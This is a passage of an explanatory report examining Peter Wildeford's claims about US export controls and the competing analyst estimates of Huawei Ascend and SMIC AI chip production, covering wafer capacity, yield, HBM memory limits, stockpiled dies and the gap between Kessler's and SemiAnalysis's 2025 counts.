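# Peter Wildeford's estimates of Huawei and SMIC AI chip production

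## What Wildeford estimated, and how an AI chip is made

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs a line of AI chips called Ascend. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), makes the processors for them. Since October 2022, export controls imposed by the United States and some of its allies have restricted sales to China of AI chips, the fast memory that goes into them and the machines that make both. If Huawei and SMIC could produce enough good chips on their own, the controls would reduce American companies' sales and do little to slow Chinese AI. If they can't, the controls limit how much computing power Chinese developers have.

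Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst, believes that China cannot make enough advanced AI chips to replace American ones, and that export controls are a main reason. The wafer and chip counts usually cited for this view come largely from other analysts and from officials.

Wildeford is Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy organisation in Washington. He describes the work as "advocacy around AI safety, especially in DC" in MATS's *Peter Wildeford*, his mentor profile for a research training programme, and he is introduced with the same title in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*. He co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, where he has been Chief Strategy Officer, according to IAPS's *Peter Wildeford*, and Chief Advisory Executive, according to the host in Center for AI Policy's *Peter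 Wildeford on AI Policy*. Before that he spent five years as a data scientist and software engineer. MATS also describes him as a top-20 forecaster on Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored for accuracy. That record is a reason to take his judgement of uncertain questions seriously, but it is not direct evidence about chip factories, and his job is to argue for policies in this area.

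### Wildeford's statements, in date order

On 6 August 2025, Wildeford (2025) published "Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls" in his newsletter, *The Power Law*. The subtitle was "Loosening restrictions now would surrender America's technological advantage". Wildeford makes a factual claim in the title, that neither Z.ai, a Chinese developer of language models, nor Huawei, a Chinese chip designer, has escaped the controls. He makes a policy claim in the subtitle, which requires more than the factual one because it also assumes that chips sold to China would help China more than they would help the United States. He states both claims flatly, without a probability or a number of chips.

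Wildeford published his post during a debate over loosening export controls on AI chips. Three weeks earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced that the company would resume selling its H20 chip in China. On the day of the post, *The Wall Street Journal* ran an op-ed by Aaron Ginn titled "China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy". A letter in the same newspaper, *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), objected that Ginn had mistaken the purpose of the controls, which was to slow China down, not to cut it off completely. This distinction also matters for reading Wildeford's title. A capable model from Z.ai or a working chip from Huawei would show that the controls had not cut China off completely, but testing whether they had slowed it down requires quantities.

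Erich Grunewald, not Wildeford, wrote the newsletter's next two posts on chips, "Compute is a strategic resource" (1 September 2025) and "Explainer: How AI Chips Are Made" (5 September 2025). *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, the edition of the first post published by the think tank IAPS, puts the United States at about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China at 15 percent. It credits both numbers to the research group Epoch AI, so the 15 percent is not Wildeford's estimate. That figure covers the machines China has, including imported ones, so it doesn't estimate how much SMIC can make.

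In October 2025 the dispute moved to the B30A, a chip that Nvidia was reportedly planning for China with half the performance of its flagship. In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against the sale using figures from Saif Khan, who was presenting a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. Khan cited five analysts as finding that Huawei's 2025 output would be 1 to 4 percent of US AI chips. This fits Wildeford's conclusion closely, but Mowshowitz does not quote Wildeford.

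In a 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wildeford discussed a cooperative pause, an agreement between the United States and China to stop building more powerful AI for a time. He argued that the export controls make such an agreement easier to reach, though some people think they make it harder. In his view, China would agree to a pause only if the alternative was "a race they're losing", so giving up the advantage in computing power before the talks would be like disarming before signing the arms treaty. He added that the controls had already done their diplomatic damage, and that easing them would not restore China's trust. Wildeford, who works on export control policy, called the reasoning "basic negotiation theory" and cited no data.

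The argument about a pause depends on an estimate of Chinese chip production but doesn't include one. If Huawei could fill the gap at home within a year or two, Washington would have little leverage. Neither the headline claims of August 2025 nor the comment of 2026 gives any reason to attribute a figure for Huawei's or SMIC's output to Wildeford.

### From wafer to finished chip

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Machines build circuits on it layer by layer. They coat the disc with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, etch the pattern into the material below, add new material, and repeat the process dozens of times. The finished wafer carries many copies of the same rectangular circuit, which a saw cuts apart into pieces called dies. Factories state their capacity in wafers per month, so most estimates of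 Chinese output begin with that number.

The projection step, lithography, largely determines how fine the circuits can be. The best machines for it use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and as Grunewald notes, only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC cannot buy them, so it uses older machines that work with longer-wavelength light. To draw lines finer than one exposure allows, SMIC splits a pattern over several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment. SMIC makes Ascend dies this way on a 7nm-class process, where "7nm" names a generation of technology and is no longer the measured size of anything on the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker that manufactures Nvidia's chips, began volume production at 7nm in 2018 and has since moved several generations ahead. TSMC also made many of Huawei's earlier dies.

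Some dies on every wafer fail because of a speck of dust or a badly aligned layer. Yield is the share of dies that work well enough to use. These can include dies with a few processing cores switched off, if the designer built in spares. Large dies have lower yields than small ones because a single flaw spoils a bigger piece of the wafer, and the dies in AI chips are among the largest made. Wccftech's *Mizuho* reported an estimate by the Japanese bank Mizuho that SMIC's yield in 2025 was about 30 percent. Other analysts assume different yields, and the choice greatly changes the estimated number of chips.

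A die must be packaged before it becomes a finished chip, and some chips contain more than one die. Huawei's main AI chip was the Ascend 910B until the 910C, which puts two 910B dies in one package. A million usable dies therefore make at most half a million 910Cs, and mistaking the number of dies for the number of 910Cs would overstate production by a factor of two. Huawei has since released the 950 series.

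The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A manufacturer stacks several thin memory dies, runs vertical connections through them and sells the result as a single unit, so analysts count HBM in stacks. The stacks must sit right beside the processor to deliver data fast enough. A language model consists of billions of stored numbers that the processor must read repeatedly as it produces text, and ordinary memory delivers them too slowly to keep it busy. Wccftech reports that the 910C can read up to 3.2 terabytes from its memory each second. Without HBM, a Chinese factory can sell very little as an AI chip, even if it has plenty of good processor dies.

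Most of the world's HBM comes from South Korea. Analysts expect the Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) to supply a domestic version. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, CXMT has faced somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC, but it also cannot buy EUV machines or several other advanced tools that make memory production efficient. Epoch AI considers HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production, ahead of the processor dies.

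During packaging, manufacturers mount the dies and memory stacks on a common base that carries signals between them, then seal and test the assembly. Packaging yield is the share of chips that survive this stage. A failure here is expensive because it can destroy working dies and memory stacks together.

One more source of supply complicates the count. Huawei holds a die bank, a stockpile of Ascend dies that TSMC made, and can package those alongside SMIC's. Huawei's output of chips in a given year can therefore be well above what SMIC's factories produced. Put together, the steps give a simple formula for the number of finished chips, N:

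N = p × min[ (W × D × y + B) / d , H / h ]

W is the number of wafers SMIC devotes to Ascend in the period, D is the number of dies on each wafer, and y is the yield. B is the number of dies Huawei takes from the bank, and d is the number of dies in each chip. H is the number of HBM stacks available, h is the number each chip needs, and p is the packaging yield. The "min" means that whichever is scarcer, dies or memory, limits production.

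In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each and a yield of 30 percent give 18,000 good dies. With two dies per chip and no dies added from the bank, that is enough for 9,000 chips, of which 8,100 survive packaging at a 90 percent yield. If there is memory for only 5,000 chips, the total falls to 4,500 after packaging, and a higher yield at SMIC would not raise it. Two analysts can therefore agree on everything about SMIC and still publish very different totals if one of them leaves out memory.

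The total then needs a unit, because an Ascend chip and an Nvidia chip do different amounts of work. Analysts often convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, with the same computing power. The conversion is inexact because it depends on which chip, number format and kind of performance the analyst picks, and because chips don't reach their advertised speeds in use. Wccftech lists the 910C at 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and describes it as on par with the H100. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion on the same measure, so 100,000 910Cs would be roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI puts the newer Ascend 950, which it calls Huawei's most powerful chip, at only about half an H100.

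### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

The export controls have reached these steps of production one after another. In October 2022, the Biden administration banned the sale to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the ban was meant to "maximize the United States' AI advantage over China" by making it hard to gather chips in very large numbers. The same package restricted chipmaking equipment, the part that affects SMIC.

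Nvidia responded with chips designed to fall just below the limits. The rules of 17 October 2023 targeted that practice. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, read them as an attempt to deter the leading chip companies from developing high-performance products for China at all, and to prevent evasion by extending the restrictions on chips and tools to more countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had even less raw computing power.

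The administration expanded the rules again in December 2024, as ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes. Earlier rules had restricted the chips China could import, and this round added HBM, the memory Huawei needed for its own chips. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* favoured tough controls but criticised the policy as too complex, and wanted simpler rules backed by billion-dollar fines.

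Under President Trump the rules on finished chips changed several times. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025. On 15 July Huang said they would resume because Washington had indicated it would soon grant licences, Asia Times reported. By August the arrangement included a 15 percent fee on exports, which ChinaTalk discussed in *EMERGENCY POD*. China then turned the chips down, for reasons Mowshowitz called opaque. In November the administration refused to allow exports of a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B30A, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

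On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, an older design than Blackwell but far stronger than the H20. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the administration feared that strict controls would hand China's large domestic market to Huawei once Huawei had an alternative to offer. Within days David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the decision, doubted that it would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

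The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials now review licence applications case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The terms include a 25 percent charge and a 50 percent cap on volume. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cap would let through about 900,000 H200-equivalents, and expresses doubt that the government could enforce the conditions inside China. IFP (2026) put the possible total at up to one million chips and calculated that, adjusted for computing power, this would give Chinese AI developers about four times as many chips as China could make for itself in 2026. The accuracy of that ratio depends on the estimate of Chinese production used to calculate it.

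## Calculations from factory capacity, yield and memory supply

Bottom-up estimates of Huawei's production start with SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory and work forward to finished chips, with the scarcer of the two setting the limit. In the formula given earlier, poor yield means a low y and scarce HBM means a low H. Either would support Wildeford's claim that Huawei is not defeating the controls. SMIC's engineers can raise yield through practice on machines they already have, but more HBM requires CXMT to install production lines that it mostly lacks, or someone to smuggle the stacks in.

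### How many wafers SMIC gives to Ascend

SMIC made about 20,000 7nm wafers a month in early 2025 and was aiming for 50,000 a month by the end of the year, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Its sources said that SMIC had been held back by a shortage of American etching, deposition and inspection tools, not lithography machines, and had since obtained the missing tools inside China.

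Six months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative.

Later reporting is hard to reconcile with that. In February 2026, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cited a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that China as a whole makes fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month and wants to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity, which depends on installed machines, with the number of wafers actually made. But TrendForce also describes SMIC's limited advanced capacity as an obstacle for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, and a factory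 with customers waiting would not normally leave half its lines idle. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for everything at 22nm and below, so 45,000 at 7nm alone would fit only near the top of that range.

Ascend gets only part of the total because SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors on the same lines. Patel and colleagues note that these small dies have made better business sense. Morgan Stanley expects 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

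JP Morgan's forecast is lower still. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that the bank expects Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 dies from Chinese factories in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. The bank counts "700 mm²-equivalent" dies, each slightly larger than a 910B die. Tom's Hardware treats the result as close to the number of processors, which is right for the single-die 910B, but the number of dual-die 910Cs would be half that. At 16 good dies per wafer, the yield CSIS reports, making the 2026 total would take only 4,200 to 4,400 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues' baseline goes up to 20,000. Analysts' estimates differ by a factor of almost five for Ascend wafers and about two for yield.

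Some of the published totals cannot be right as printed. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million dies, including defective ones, so the claim can only be true per year. Tom's Hardware gives it as a yearly figure, but then attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of more than 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026, from half of SMIC's output at a yield below 50 percent. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months would hold 7.2 million dies, of which fewer than 3.6 million would work.

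### Yield

A 910B die measures about 666 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. The yield estimate comes from a source who told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies, or 20 percent, work at full performance. An unknown number of others work at reduced performance, but Huawei's customers have little interest in those.

The *Financial Times* had reported a yield of about 40 percent in February 2025, citing two anonymous people. CSIS's industry sources, also anonymous, said this was wrong. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted degraded dies as good ones, so both figures could describe the same wafers. SMIC does not publish its Ascend yield, so outsiders cannot verify either figure. A model that uses the 20 percent yield is no more reliable than the one source for that figure, even if its wafer count is exact.

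Morgan Stanley's forecast falls between the two, at about 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech. For 2026, Tom's Hardware reports only that SMIC still gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does at equivalent nodes.

A simple model of defects gives a rough check on the reported yield. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one shrinks exponentially with area: y = e^(−δA), where A is the die's area and δ is the number of defects per unit of area. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI assumes that SMIC makes a 137 mm² phone processor at a yield of 70 percent, and calculates that an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would yield 12 percent. The same calculation for a 910B die gives about 18 percent, close to the 20 percent that CSIS's source reported. This agreement is only mild support, because the 70 percent is an assumption, at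 the top of the 50 to 70 percent range that CSIS gives for SMIC's phone chips. CSIS puts the defect-free yield of Nvidia's processors at about 41.5 percent when the company moved to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020, roughly twice SMIC's figure.

Packaging yield is just as uncertain. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging. Epoch AI assumes 80 percent for Huawei's earlier production. Tom's Hardware estimates that 5 million dies would make 2.25 million 910Cs, which implies a yield of 90 percent at two dies per chip.

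### A worked example

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose SMIC allocates 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend for a year, which is more than Nikkei's sources think all of China makes. At 16 good dies per wafer, that yields 320,000 dies a month, or 3.84 million a year. Each 910C uses two dies, so there are enough for 1.92 million chips. At a packaging yield of 75 percent, 1.44 million of those would be usable.

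Each 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will make two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips before packaging losses and 187,500 after them. If Huawei has no other memory, it can finish only that many chips, and most of the processor dies stay in storage.

| Ascend wafers a month | Yield | HBM stacks a year | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Finished 910Cs |
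|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 2 million | 1,920,000 | 250,000 | 187,500 |
| 20,000 | 40% | 2 million | 3,840,000 | 250,000 | 187,500 |
| 20,000 | 20% | 4 million | 1,920,000 | 500,000 | 375,000 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 2 million | 192,000 | 250,000 | 144,000 |

On these inputs, memory supply limits how many 910Cs Huawei can finish. Doubling the memory would double the total, but it makes no difference whether SMIC's yield is 20 or 40 percent, a figure that is disputed. Dies become the limit only if Ascend gets fewer than about 2,600 wafers a month or, at 20,000 a month, if yield falls below 3 percent. Patel and colleagues also find that memory is the limit, using their own inputs. They estimate that production in 2026 would be over 5 million 910Cs if HBM were plentiful, and about 300,000 without foreign supplies.

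The example also leaves out production time. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished dies, and that packaging and assembly take another two. TSMC needs 90 to 100 days for the first stage at 7nm, according to Tom's Hardware, and one to two months for packaging. On JP Morgan's estimate, chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. While capacity is growing, those wafers are fewer than the 2026 capacity figure suggests.

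### How much HBM CXMT can make

CXMT has plenty of wafer capacity but lacks the equipment to make the vertical connections and bond the dies into HBM stacks. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at a little over 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month in 2025, and calculate that less than half of this could in principle make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year.

Analysts disagree about how long this will hold CXMT back. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, an article from late 2025, argues that a lack of advanced equipment will keep stalling Chinese HBM as long as the controls hold. It places CXMT at HBM2, more than two generations behind the Korean and American makers. Patel and colleagues expect faster progress. They think that older bonding machines can do the work more slowly at little extra cost, that Japanese suppliers still sell CXMT the tools for the vertical connections, and that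 CXMT will probably be able to make HBM3E, a much newer generation, in 2026. But they forecast only about 2 million stacks that year, because CXMT still has to convert its lines and improve its yields.

The generation of HBM matters as much as the number of stacks. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest chip with the faster memory, needs HBM3 or better. If CXMT were still making HBM2, Huawei could not use its stacks in that chip.

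Epoch AI starts from wafers rather than a number of stacks. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month, which are 5,000 in late 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75 percent of the resulting memory in 2026, because other Chinese chip designers also want HBM, and adds a small contribution from a second maker, XMC. That gives Huawei enough memory for about 240,000 950DTs.

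Epoch AI's timing assumptions have a large effect on this number. It treats 30,000 wafers a month as the rate CXMT reaches in December 2026, not the average for the year, and allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip. Taking 30,000 as the average and ignoring the lag would give 360,000 wafers for 2026. If CXMT's production instead grows steadily through the year, it starts about 86,000 wafers by the end of July, plus at most 25,000 in the last five months of 2025. Epoch AI puts the combined effect of the two adjustments at a factor of four, so forecasters who agree on CXMT's expansion plan can still publish totals for 2026 that differ severalfold.

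SemiAnalysis's forecast of 2 million stacks is closer to Epoch AI's estimate than it looks, because the stacks differ in size. The 950DT that Epoch AI models has four stacks of 24 gigabytes each, so 240,000 of them hold fewer than a million stacks. The 910C has eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI's 950DTs therefore hold about 23 million gigabytes in total, and the 187,500 910Cs in the worked example hold 24 million. This agreement is weaker than it looks, since SemiAnalysis's conversion gives Huawei all of CXMT's HBM, and Epoch AI built its estimate on SemiAnalysis's wafer counts. A forecast in stacks is of little use without the stack size. Tom's Hardware gives 2.2 million stacks and a range of 250,000 to 400,000 910Cs, but 2.2 million stacks are enough for only 275,000 910Cs at eight stacks per chip.

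### Chips without HBM

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues considered whether Huawei could use GDDR or LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in graphics cards and phones. They judged it unsuitable for leading language models that rely on reinforcement learning, and for serving models at large scale. Without that alternative, they expected China to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

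Huawei appears to have taken the option anyway. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Half of them are 950PRs, which probably use memory similar to LPDDR. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Only the remaining 240,000 depend on Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis's forecast for domestic HBM has held up reasonably well, but its forecast of a fall in total production has not.

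Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses LPDDR rather than HBM from the chip's specifications, CXMT's ample supply of LPDDR, and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Tom's Hardware describes the memory as HBM that Huawei developed with CXMT. If that description is right, CXMT's output of HBM is several times what either forecast allows.

Slower memory slows the 950PR considerably in some work but very little in other work. The chip can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and read 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, or 625 operations for every byte. A one-byte weight takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model handles. To keep the processor busy, the chip must therefore use every weight it reads for about 310 tokens. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes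 a second, so it needs to use each weight for only about 125 tokens.

During prefill, the stage when a model processes a long prompt, it handles thousands of tokens together and easily meets that threshold. When the model generates an answer, it produces one token at a time for each user, so the chip would have to serve hundreds of users at once to meet it, and each user's conversation adds more data to read. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR for prefill and keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT.

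The same arithmetic supports an objection to treating HBM as an absolute limit on Chinese AI. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, also processes huge numbers of tokens together, so chips without HBM could do some of that work, though less efficiently. They would be much weaker at reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of the computation writing out attempts one token at a time. Huawei's plans give the objection only limited support, since Tom's Hardware describes the 950PR as mainly for running models and the 950DT as the chip for training. Training on Ascend also faces obstacles besides memory. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to get a run to finish. Epoch AI cites this as evidence that Huawei's software is immature.

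Once half of Huawei's chips need no HBM, SMIC's wafer supply and yield again affect how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the tightest limit through 2028 and says its figures would be upper bounds if processor dies or packaging ran short first. It took its figure of 750,000 950PRs from a reported Huawei shipment plan and checked it against CXMT's LPDDR capacity, rather than calculating it from memory supply. Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units, but that report, like the shipment plan, reflects Huawei's own expectations.

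The 910C uses two dies of about 665 mm², while the 950 uses two of about 400 mm², probably to raise yield. At the defect density that gives the 910B a 20 percent yield, about 38 percent of 400 mm² dies would be usable. About 140 of these dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce enough for about 27 chips before packaging, compared with 8 for the 910C. With packaging losses of 25 percent, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would require about 4,400 wafers a month, which is at the top of the range implied by JP Morgan's forecast for 2026.

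However, SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3, a newer process than the N+2 it used for the 910B. TrendForce still rates N+2 as the Chinese process with the best stability and yield. If N+3 produces 50% more defects, the requirement rises to about 7,100 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley's estimate of SMIC's capacity for Ascend chips is high enough to meet that requirement, but JP Morgan's is not.

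## Stockpiles, and why counts for 2025 disagree

A stockpile of parts lets Huawei temporarily finish more chips than it could sustain every year. Suppose a company makes enough parts for 100,000 chips a year and has bought parts for another 400,000. If it uses up the stockpile evenly over two years, it ships 300,000 chips a year during that time and 100,000 in the third year. An analyst who took the first two years as the company's normal output would overestimate the third by a factor of three.

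Huawei and its suppliers stockpiled TSMC dies, foreign HBM and chipmaking tools. Wildeford does not separate stockpiled parts from new ones in his August 2025 headline or his 2026 comment. Chips that Huawei built from foreign parts are weak evidence that it can do without foreign suppliers, which supports his view. But Huawei got those parts by evading the controls or buying ahead of them, so they also show how much got past the controls he defends.

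### Dies from TSMC

Huawei is on a US trade blacklist that should have prevented it from buying from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. The research firm TechInsights then found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B. *The Chip Blockade Tightens* (Harrison, 2024) recounts that the US government ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping chips of 7nm and below to China.

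CSIS put the die bank at more than 2 million dies in March 2025. Zafar reports in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* that CSIS's sources thought this was enough for a million 910Cs. The headline's 750,000 assumes that a quarter of the chips fail in packaging. Six months later, Patel and colleagues put the die bank at more than 2.9 million. The reported spending of $500 million works out to $250 a die on the lower count and about $170 on the higher one, but the price Sophgo paid per wafer is unknown, so we can't use the spending to tell which count is right.

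Either way, the die bank was large compared with what Huawei shipped. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were dual-die 910Cs. If all the chips other than the 910Cs were single-die 910Bs, the two years' shipments used about 2 million dies, or 2.6 million if a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, so a bank of 2.9 million dies could have supplied all of them.

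Huawei also used SMIC's dies. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, from autumn 2024, reported that Huawei had already run tens of thousands of wafers of its main AI processor at SMIC. But the shipment totals alone are almost no help in estimating how much SMIC can make.

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. They expected production to continue because they thought SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. If they are right, SMIC was adding to Huawei's stock of dies while the number of TSMC dies in it fell. Under JP Morgan's much lower forecast, Chinese-made dies would cover less than half of 2025 shipments, and the die bank would have had to supply the rest.

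TSMC may still be helping indirectly. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has its network switches and server processors made there through shell companies. They also note that TSMC makes phone processors for the Chinese brands Oppo and Xiaomi. Each of these orders leaves SMIC with capacity it can use for Ascend chips.

### Foreign HBM

China bought its HBM more openly. Chinese firms could import it in huge volumes until the December 2024 rules, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. Samsung had failed to win a place in Western AI chips and had stock to sell, and buyers knew from months of press coverage that the rules were coming.

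Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks in all. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million between the rule's announcement on 2 December and the full compliance deadline on 31 December. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the purchases in that final month at over $1 billion.

At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That number assumes that Huawei gets all the memory and loses none of it in packaging. Epoch AI makes neither assumption, and its calculation shows how quickly the store shrinks:

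- It gives Huawei 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. At 16 gigabytes each, they hold 166 million gigabytes.
- It then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and in 2025, which it puts at 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, those chips consumed about 122 million gigabytes.
- The remaining 45 million gigabytes would go into 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.

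Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Their forecast differs from Epoch AI's estimate largely because of which chips are assumed to have used the stockpile. If all the Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 drew on it, and Epoch AI's other assumptions hold, Huawei would have entered 2026 with memory for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Huawei made earlier in 2024 because it dates the stockpiling to the last months of that year. This seems the better approach, though some of Samsung's 11.4 million stacks may have arrived sooner.

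Some HBM also reached China after the ban. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Huawei was still getting Samsung memory through two companies, Faraday and CoAsia. Patel and colleagues said the memory was shipped attached to chips that did not work. In September 2025 they thought this trade had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. Epoch AI estimates how much memory was smuggled by assuming that all of the companies' revenue above the usual level came from smuggled memory at $15 a gigabyte. That would be enough memory for about 150,000 extra 910Cs, but Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly uncertain and speculative".

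China's requests in negotiations with the US suggest that memory, rather than processor dies, was in short supply. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. They may have asked only for what they thought they could get, but a government short of processor dies would have had reason to ask for the machines or the access too.

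### Chipmaking tools

Huawei can use a die or a memory stack only once, while an etching machine bought in 2024 can process wafers for many years. Stockpiled tools therefore add lasting capacity, as long as someone supplies parts and repairs. Rhodium Group notes that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron still service machines that SMIC depends on. If they stopped, the machines would wear out or break down, and the supply of working tools would shrink, much as the stockpiles of dies and memory shrink with use. No one has published a date for when this would happen. The timing would depend on how many spare parts the factories hold and how well Chinese firms can copy them.

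SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's own network of factories spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27 percent more than in 2023. The network had bought effectively nothing in 2022, and by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer of this equipment. SemiAnalysis published the estimate before the end of 2024, so part of it was a forecast. The estimate also depends on which companies SemiAnalysis assigns to Huawei, since many of them don't have Huawei in their names.

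Chinese buyers had time to place these orders because the allies did not act together. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often match new American rules six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies rush to place years' worth of orders during the gap. CXMT did the same in 2024 because it expected to be blacklisted, but it was not.

Other tools get in under rules that allow equipment for older chips. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC factories joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One is on the US blacklist, and the other can import tools because it officially makes only older chips. Equipment has also been shipped illegally. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony by the Commerce Department official who runs the controls, lists a $252 million settlement with the American toolmaker Applied Materials over illegal transshipment of chipmaking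 equipment.

The $7.3 billion contributed little to the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote that, as of September 2025, SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips. Any Ascends from the new factories would come later, so counts for those two years may overstate what Huawei could make without foreign dies and memory, and may also omit capacity it had already paid for.

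### Kessler's 200,000 and SemiAnalysis's 805,000

Jeffrey Kessler, under secretary of commerce for industry and security, gave the lowest well-known count in testimony to a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025) announced the hearing. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000, omitting "at or below" and "capacity".

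SemiAnalysis's count for the same year is four times as high, and Patel and colleagues say they think the 200,000 figure is far off. Part of the gap could come from counting different chips. The headline over Kessler's quotation refers to "advanced" AI chips, and if he meant only the 910C, the comparable SemiAnalysis figure is 653,000. That would remove 152,000 chips, or about a quarter, from the gap of 605,000. But Kessler spoke of Ascend chips in general, so even this adjustment may be too large.

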